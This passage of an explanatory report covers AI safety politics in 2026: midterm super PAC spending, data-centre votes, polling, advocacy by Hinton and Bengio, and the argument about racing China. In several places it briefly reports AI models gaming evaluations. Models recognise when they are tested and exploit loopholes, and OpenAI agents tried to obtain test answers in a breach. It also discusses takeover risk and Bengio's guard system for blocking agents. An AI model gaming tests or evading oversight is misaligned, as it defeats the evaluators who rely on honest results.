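The safety side's two-to-one advantage in spending is misleading because it leaves out the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put behind Lasher. With that included, spending against Bores or for Lasher came to about $18 million, compared with $19 million for Bores. Observers had expected Lasher to win anyway, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. The $19 million probably helped Bores, who started in single digits. The race was a poor test of whether Democrats wanted AI safety laws, because both leading candidates had sponsored one.

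The clearest effects were on Leading the Future. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, announced he would not give again.

### The November results

The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, taking more than 40 House seats from Republicans. By then both AI networks had mostly withdrawn from close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The big exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million in the last weeks of the campaign trying to save the Republican senator Darline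 Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The win counts below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The party details and the populist groups' results come from Gage.

| Group | Overall result | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
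| Leading the Future | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled | Jared Moskowitz held a contested Florida seat | Lost all three competitive races it entered, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | 10 of 17 candidates won | Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Bob Brooks and Brian Poindexter won | Four House candidates lost; Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five targets lost | Jimmy Gomez of California lost | Four lost |
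| Tomorrow Together | All six targets lost | None targeted | Six lost |

Gage calls Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together the AI populists. They think the main problem is who controls AI, and they try to make accepting the industry's money a political liability. Their combined record, in which all 11 targets lost, counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him.

Leading the Future has the higher win rate only because it chose safer seats. Party explains most of the other results. Gage names 21 candidates whom these four groups supported or opposed. All the Democrats won and all the Republicans lost, except for Ricketts and Gomez. A Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, so his race is the best evidence that the populist groups changed a result, though it is only one race. Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who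 beat him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

The defeat of Republicans Public First had supported hurt the group's larger plan. Carson and Stewart wanted leaders in both parties to champion AI safety, and they had backed Republicans who distrusted big technology companies. Those candidates lost because their party did badly, regardless of their views on AI.

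### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the election range from about $50 million to $117 million.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only |
| Gage | $72.3 million | Official records of AI-focused super PACs, including the populist ones, up to 6 November |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests, as the writer Molly White tracked them |
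| NDTV Profit | At least $117 million | Public First's own figure of $63 million plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future |

Gage's count covers independent expenditures, the money that groups report spending to urge a vote for or against a candidate. That category excludes staff, research and many issue advertisements, which probably explains much of the gap between the trackers and Public First's own figure. Late filings also affect the totals. Graham's industry support is $3.2 million in the official records that Gage used and $4.8 million in press reports.

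Fundraising claims are even less reliable. Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The larger figure covers the whole network. Other announcements included pledges, which may never be paid, as Brockman's second $25 million shows.

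Both Gage's and NDTV Profit's figures show that groups favouring regulation spent more than those opposing it, contrary to the usual picture of a rich industry and poor activists. Gage's count was $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Elon Musk spent far more than either side, putting more than $445 million into the election, mostly for Republicans.

### The votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. They chose new limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

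The counts vary here too. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a tally for the whole year by the election website Ballotpedia, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against the industry. Some reports count 21 measures in Ohio and others count 18. Both numbers are right because 18 communities voted and one of them, Wilmington, decided four separate zoning changes (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*).

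The measures varied widely in strength. In Ohio, nearly 77 per cent of voters in Upper Sandusky chose to ban data centres within the city limits, while voters in Piqua approved a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had voted for a Meta project. Elsewhere the limits applied only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a period such as 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautioned that half the measures came from one state, which is a reason not to treat 40 out of 41 as a national average. National polls also show opposition, however. In a September survey of 1,503 likely voters by The New York Times and Siena University, 61 per cent opposed building AI data centres and 34 per cent supported it, according to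 TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

Most of this opposition has little to do with the safety movement's concerns. When the Times pollsters asked opponents for their main reason, 32 per cent mentioned water or the environment, 21 per cent the effect on local communities, and only 18 per cent a general distrust or dislike of AI. Local limits might slow frontier development by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build in other states or abroad, and zoning rules don't require them to test their models.

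The anger also reached much higher offices. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia won governorships for the Democrats after supporting some form of moratorium on data centres. The day after the election, Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to back a national moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

### What the public wanted from government

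Polls on regulation favoured the movement throughout the period. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). This is better evidence than most such polls provide, because Gallup's question mentioned a drawback and most people accepted it. A year later, Quinnipiac University found that about seven in ten voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails (WSHU, *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). On Election Day, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good.

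Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI in late 2025. As late as September 2026, voters in the Times survey were almost evenly split over which party they preferred on the issue, with 42 per cent choosing the Republicans and 40 per cent the Democrats. The other 18 per cent had no preference, compared with 3 per cent on immigration, according to El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*. By October, however, Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to consider AI very important to their vote, by 54 per cent to 34, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

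Leicht's doubt about priorities also remained. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reported a pre-election poll in which about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, compared with about eight in ten for lowering living costs. The trend was more encouraging for the movement. In a January survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

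### Did safety win?

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His side's preferred evidence was the NBC exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres either crucial to their vote for Congress (23 per cent) or a major factor in it (33 per cent). But Kovacevich noted that the subject ranked 19th among issues in a Times/Siena survey, according to The Blaze (2026), a conservative outlet that argued technology had really won the election.

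The two figures measure different things. Voters asked about a single issue in an exit poll can call it a major factor and say the same about prices, healthcare and the war with Iran, while a ranking shows which issue comes first. In the September Times survey, only 11 of about 1,500 voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. If Kovacevich's ranking rests on that question, a few more answers could have moved AI up several places. Pew's approach falls between the two, since it had voters rate 16 issues separately. AI came 11th, with 44 per cent calling it very important.

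Timing may also explain some of the gap. The Times pollsters finished on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay on slowing down, and the argument over AI safety intensified greatly in the seven weeks between then and the election. Neither number measures concern about safety in the movement's sense, because both questions combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of superintelligence.

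Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a survey finding from August that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites another poll, in which the Democratic share among people living within about a mile of a data centre rose from 54 per cent in May to 61 per cent in October, while the national share rose from 53 to 55 per cent. Neither finding proves that data centres changed votes, because people often adopt the views of a party they already prefer, and those who live beside a data centre may differ from other voters in many ways.

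Other evidence suggests that the backlash against AI had a small effect on the elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had ordered a pause on new permits but still lost. Kovacevich observed that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support bans did better than those who did, though that comparison does not account for how hard each state was to win. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were already angry about the cost of living and the Iran war. Democrats would probably have won the House without the backlash against AI, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

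The money seems to have mattered less than the backlash. Large donors on the Republican side failed almost everywhere, whatever their cause. Fairshake spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but he won back a seat two years after the defeat that had made Fairshake's reputation. If $64 million could not overcome the backlash in Ohio, the few hundred thousand dollars that an AI group spent on a typical House race probably decided few of them.

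The movement gained some supporters in Congress. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI Act, will join Representative Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI. Foushee narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First. Leading the Future can be less sure that the winners it backed will support its positions. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, now talks about "federal guardrails".

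Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. That would give the movement much of the leverage Leicht thought it lacked, but voters are angriest about data centres, and Democrats disagree even about those. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article listing their rival proposals. These include making companies pay for their own power, requiring local approval, ending tax breaks and halting construction, but none would place safety evaluators inside AI labs.

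Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and plans to return in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where a minority can block a bill that most voters support. Public First had hoped to gain some of those votes by helping to elect Republicans, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

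## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as public advocates

Before the AI safety movement had money for elections, its main political asset was the support of leading scientists, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. Both spent decades researching neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. SiliconANGLE (2025) credits them with several of the technologies behind today's language models. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

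A senator who can't judge a paper on neural networks can still see that Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's founders, are frightened. They are also harder to accuse of regulatory capture than Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither sells frontier models. But their technical expertise doesn't make them experts in governing AI, and they have had much less influence on American law than their fame would suggest.

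### What they fear and what they propose

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He rejects the label "doomer". In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* he placed himself between people who put the risk at zero and those who put it at 99 per cent, and said things would probably go well if people did the right things.

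Hinton's main proposal is to treat frontier models like new medicines, requiring developers to prove to an independent body that a model is safe before releasing it. He does not expect AI development to stop, because its value to science, medicine and business is too great, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that some AI models, unlike drugs, behave differently when they detect a test. Another is that approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

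Hinton also wants to change how companies train models. They now train a model on almost everything, including the words of psychopaths, and then use human feedback to suppress the bad tendencies, which he compares to painting over a rusty car. He would keep examples of bad behaviour away from a model until it had learned enough about good behaviour to recognise them as bad. In NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he said developers should spend heavily to find out whether they can make AIs that "always like us more than they like themselves".

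Bengio shares the fear but has a different technical answer. He argues that researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people", as quoted in Communications of the ACM. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on the problem. Its central idea is a system he calls Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. An ordinary AI agent chooses actions it expects to achieve some aim, whereas Scientist AI would only explain and predict. It would consider many possible explanations of the data, weight each by how well the evidence supports it, and answer questions with probabilities averaged over all of them.

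Such a system could also guard an agent. Before the agent acts, the guard estimates the probability that the action would cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if the figure is above a limit that people have set. Suppose the guard gives 90 per cent weight to an explanation under which an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and 10 per cent weight to one under which the chance is 50 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent:

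0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

With a limit of 1 per cent, the guard blocks the action. A guard that used only the most likely explanation would have allowed it. Someone still has to define harm and choose the limit, and the estimates have to stay accurate when the agent is very capable and its plans are hard to follow.

Hinton and Bengio disagree about what to build. Hinton expects people to share the planet with intelligent agents and wants those agents to be kind. Bengio would rather get as much as possible from systems that have no goals of their own. Hinton's approach fails if the agents stop being kind as they become more capable. Bengio's approach does not depend on good intentions, but companies earn money from agents, so they are more likely to use his system as a safeguard on those agents than as a replacement for them.

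### Hinton's campaign

Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. The next year he backed California's SB 1047, and the Nobel Prize soon gave him a much larger audience. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he had joined the calls to slow AI development, saying that the risk of losing control was significant and that experts were guessing at the odds.

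On 16 September, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders, Hinton and other safety experts briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Nobody testified under oath, and there is no transcript. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that "We need to slow down." Asked how long lawmakers had, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He later said the meeting had made him slightly more optimistic, but recognised that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

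Hinton was scathing about the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reported that he told The Guardian oil and asbestos companies would have liked to regulate themselves too. He said of Trump's new official name for AI, "You can't make it smarter than people just by calling it smarter than people."

The insult in that headline can't have helped the movement win Republican votes, and Hinton was already speaking mainly to Democrats. His attacks on the industry were also too broad. He told NDTV that companies claim to want regulation but tend to oppose specific proposals. That describes the fight over SB 1047 well, but Anthropic had supported SB 53. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national requirements on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to ABC News' *Divisions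 emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Hinton does not seem to expect argument alone to change policy. He told The Guardian that a "Chernobyl" might come in 2026 or 2027, such as a worldwide blackout caused by an AI attack or a hack that stopped global payments for a week. He thought the world would recover and its leaders, except Trump, would come to their senses. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) adds that he compared the summer's incidents to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. The events of 2026 partly support him, since the Mythos model and the Hugging Face breach changed more minds in Washington in a few months than three years of warnings had.

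### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton also has an annual series of public talks named after him, the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto since 2024. He founded it with the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian nonprofit that serves the financial industry, in partnership with the AI Safety Foundation. The series was meant to demystify AI for the public, according to the foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025). The 2025 speaker was Owain Evans, who studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

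Paul Christiano, who helped develop the human-feedback training method that made chatbots usable, gave the 2026 lectures from 9 to 11 November. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* lists his current positions, including senior technical adviser at CAISI, the federal testing centre, and member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. That committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, so Christiano has far more direct power over frontier AI than Hinton does. Hinton had said that autumn he did not trust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at all.

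Christiano told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that even the president could not stop them. He thought the odds would be close to even if the industry developed AI as fast as it could, but he expected slower development and a much lower risk. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated a 15 per cent chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years, and that he called any such number a subjective opinion. If he still held roughly that view, by "high risk" he meant about one chance in seven, less than many listeners would have assumed.

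His evidence was strongest on how fast AI was improving. In a test based on freelance jobs of about ten hours, AI systems had acceptably completed fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks a year earlier and now completed about 40 per cent. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. None of this shows that an AI system would try to take over. For that claim he relied on the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to their test.

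The lectures changed Hinton's message. He had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but Christiano thought it could happen in the next 18 months. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying, "And that's terrifying." On 13 November he took part in a meeting of the European Union's 27 leaders in Dublin, their first devoted to AI. The leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

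### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's largest project is a regular review of the science of AI safety, which he chairs. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned it and modelled it on the UN's climate panel. It avoids predictions of doom and political advice. More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, to a group of senior advisers that includes Hinton, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept, whereas governments must approve the climate panel's summary line by line. This gives Bengio's writers more freedom but leaves governments with less of a stake in the result.

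The first edition appeared on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credited it to 96 experts. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* lists biological and chemical attacks, manipulation of public opinion, environmental damage and loss of privacy among the risks the report covered. The experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to escape human control, but disagreed about whether later ones would be.

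Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks from the most capable systems. The table compares the two.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, copyright, privacy and the environment | Emerging risks from the most capable systems |
| Programming tasks that AI agents could complete reliably | Under 10 minutes of human work | About half an hour of human work |
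| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| United States | Took part, through the Commerce Department | Commented on drafts but did not sign |

Bengio and colleagues reported that testing models before release had become harder to do reliably, because models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability. This was the most awkward finding for American policy, because four months later Trump's June order made voluntary testing before release the centre of the federal approach. The 2026 edition also found that several companies had added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

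Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final text of the 2026 edition. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI". According to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*, he also said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. These objections cannot justify rejecting Bengio's work, which is a scientific review that recommends no policies. The refusal had little effect on the text, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all reviewed it. But it made the findings easier for American officials to ignore.

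In 2026 Bengio also became co-chair, with the journalist Maria Ressa, of a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI. Its first report, as quoted by Rudaw, found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Mila says the panel, too, made no recommendations, to avoid politicising its work. The American delegation was again unenthusiastic. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that it took part only at working level and its speaker talked about adoption and growth.

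### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

Hinton and Bengio took a much more political step on 22 October 2025, when they signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported that the one-sentence statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in".

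The prohibition applied only to systems far more capable than existing ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, just a demand for adequate safety measures. The conditions would be hard to apply because nobody said who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support was enough. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* defends the vagueness by explaining that the aim was to make opposition to superintelligence widely known, not to propose a specific policy.

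The signatories were an unusual mix that included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the populist right, Susan Rice from the Obama White House, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Castanet reported that the organisers wanted to reach Trump's supporters. More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, and the number later passed 32,000. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, did not expect the heads of the AI companies to sign, but he hoped to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in".

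The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent favoured the current lack of regulation. These figures deserve more caution than Gallup's because the institute was campaigning for that result, but the two polls' findings are broadly consistent.

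The government did not act. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that the statement was far from the views of the White House, where Kratsios had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI. But the coalition lasted. In March 2026 many of the same people, including Bengio, Bannon and Beck, endorsed a declaration of 34 principles, among them criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. In September the institute held a one-day assembly in Washington. Its scheduled speakers included Bannon, Sanders and Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

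### What politicians did with their advice

The statement's clearest apparent effect in Congress, the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, probably owed more to people inside AI companies. Sanders hosted Hinton a week before the two lawmakers unveiled their bill, but he had already called for a ban on 3 September. In that call he cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the company scientists who had signed the July letter, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Because they were still building AI, they made better witnesses for a ban than Hinton, who had left the industry three years earlier. Sanders's other main evidence was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

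The bill also went further than the statement, since its ban was permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a part that attracted less attention, which would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. This was Hinton's own favourite idea, and Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had suggested something similar that spring. Hinton may have helped to make the comparison with drug approval respectable, but it is old and fairly obvious, so it is hard to show that Sanders or Hassett got it from him.

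The best evidence of Bengio's direct influence dates from 2023. In July he testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. In September the two senators proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced AI, but the proposal did not become law. Bengio cannot take sole credit for it, because Altman had suggested a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May.

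In California both men supported SB 1047, but Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then enlisted experts to advise the state, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. Their work led to the weaker SB 53. Newsom could reject SB 1047 and still listen to scientists because eminent scientists disagreed about the bill.

### The dispute over scientific authority

The most prominent scientist on the other side is LeCun, who in 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." He argued that language models did not understand the physical world and could not really reason or plan, and that researchers should worry about controlling superhuman machines only once they had some idea how to build a machine as clever as a house cat. His claim about reasoning now looks wrong, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026. His claim about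 the physical world may still hold, but an agent does not need to understand the physical world very well to break into computers. Bengio has replied that governments should prepare for every plausible outcome, including the one in which progress slows.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objected in 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fears of extinction to bring about rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak about the threat. That is a good defence of his own motives, but it doesn't clear the companies. Ng has also argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this argument because OpenAI's agents did their damage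 during a test, before anyone had put them to a particular use.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September 2026 that Hinton's 10 per cent figure was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Hinton replied to critics of his numbers that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that the numbers were meant to show that the risk was serious. He also noted that Huang wants to sell more chips. Huang is right that no calculation produced the figure, and his financial interest doesn't change that. But the case for precautions does not depend on the exact number. If Hinton's estimate were ten times too high, a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would still justify a great deal of testing. The argument does depend on some evidence that the risk is real, because anyone can attach a small probability to an imaginary catastrophe. In 2026 the behaviour of AI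 agents provided more of that evidence than Hinton's reputation could.

Hinton's record as a forecaster of AI's effects on society is mixed. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Radiologists were still in demand a decade later, partly because they do much more than read scans. He has since said he spoke too broadly. He misjudged how a profession works, not what neural networks can learn. Much of AI policy also depends on questions about how people and institutions behave, such as whether companies would obey a rule or whether China would match a slowdown, and his Nobel Prize in physics gives him no special authority on those questions.

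The safety report is a better basis for expert advice than either man's personal opinion because its senior advisers include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of predictions about superintelligence. A politician who distrusts Hinton can check whether a claim survived review by people who disagree with him.

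## The argument that slowing down would give China the lead

When Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a slowdown in September 2026, their main reason was China. JD Vance's case for speed in Paris had been mostly economic. The argument about China is more about national security, and it has four premises:

1. The first country to build the strongest AI will gain a lasting advantage.
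2. America's lead over China is small.
3. Safety rules would shrink that lead.
4. China would not slow down too.

Trump stated the argument's first premise as "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by WYSO). In March 2026 he had tied leadership in AI to dominance on the battlefield, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. The second premise is that the American lead is small. David Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). He had also warned in 2025 that strict rules could cede the AI market to China. Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Trump told CBS in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He did not mind some guardrails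 in America, as long as they did not leave it in "a deep second position".

Technology companies were using the argument long before Trump's second term. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Companies that want contracts and light regulation have a reason to make this argument, though they may still be right about China.

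### Is there one winner?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the first premise is a mistake. In *The core misconception that is driving American AI policy*, he compares the two countries to Coke and Pepsi. China and America both make cars and software, and neither has the whole market. He argues that, short of nuclear war, China could not stop Google or Amazon from selling AI services, and America could not stop Chinese companies from serving their own customers. Each government can also keep the other country's products out of its hospitals and weapons. Since the labs use similar methods and borrow each other's published ideas, he expects any lead to be small and to change hands.

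In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3. Marcus then predicted a tie in *China has all but caught up* and proposed an international research effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The prediction looks weaker now, because American models pulled further ahead that autumn. But his main point does not depend on a tie, since a country can be six months behind and still run a large AI industry.

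Marcus is most convincing about ordinary commerce. According to Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman also thinks the race has no finish line, but he believes being first matters for cybersecurity and the military, and much less for the wider economy. Even the military advantage may be smaller than it sounds. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of three to six months matters little on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to integrate new AI. A country with a slightly worse model could win by putting it to use sooner.

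Hacking is different, because an intelligence agency can use a new model almost at once. A government that had a model like Claude Mythos six months before its rival could repair its own systems or break into the rival's. That is a real advantage, but it shrinks when the rival gets a similar model.

The leader probably has to keep pulling away for the advantage to last, and recursive self-improvement could make that happen. If the leading country's AI built a much better successor while the rival's was still learning to do research, a gap of a few months might become impossible to close, and the comparison with Coke and Pepsi would fail. But this is also the situation in which safety researchers most fear losing control, and a country that can't control its AI gains nothing from being ahead. The rival might also try to stop the leader. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*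 (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and the same Alexandr Wang, who argued that an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on data centres.

### How large is the lead?

Trump often says the United States leads "by a lot". PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* found that experts put the lead at months. His claim weakens his case against safety rules, since a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. The table adds estimates from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

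| Who made the estimate | How far China is behind | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David Sacks, June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | PolitiFact |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 6 months | PolitiFact |
| Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, January 2026 | 6 to 18 months to match the best new American model | PolitiFact |
| Epoch AI | About 7 months on average | ChinaTalk |
| Mozilla, September 2026, open-weight models only | 3 to 6 months | Tom's Hardware |
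| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Freedom Bunker |

Most of these figures depend on public release dates. ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. China also has unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the gap between the two countries' most advanced systems.

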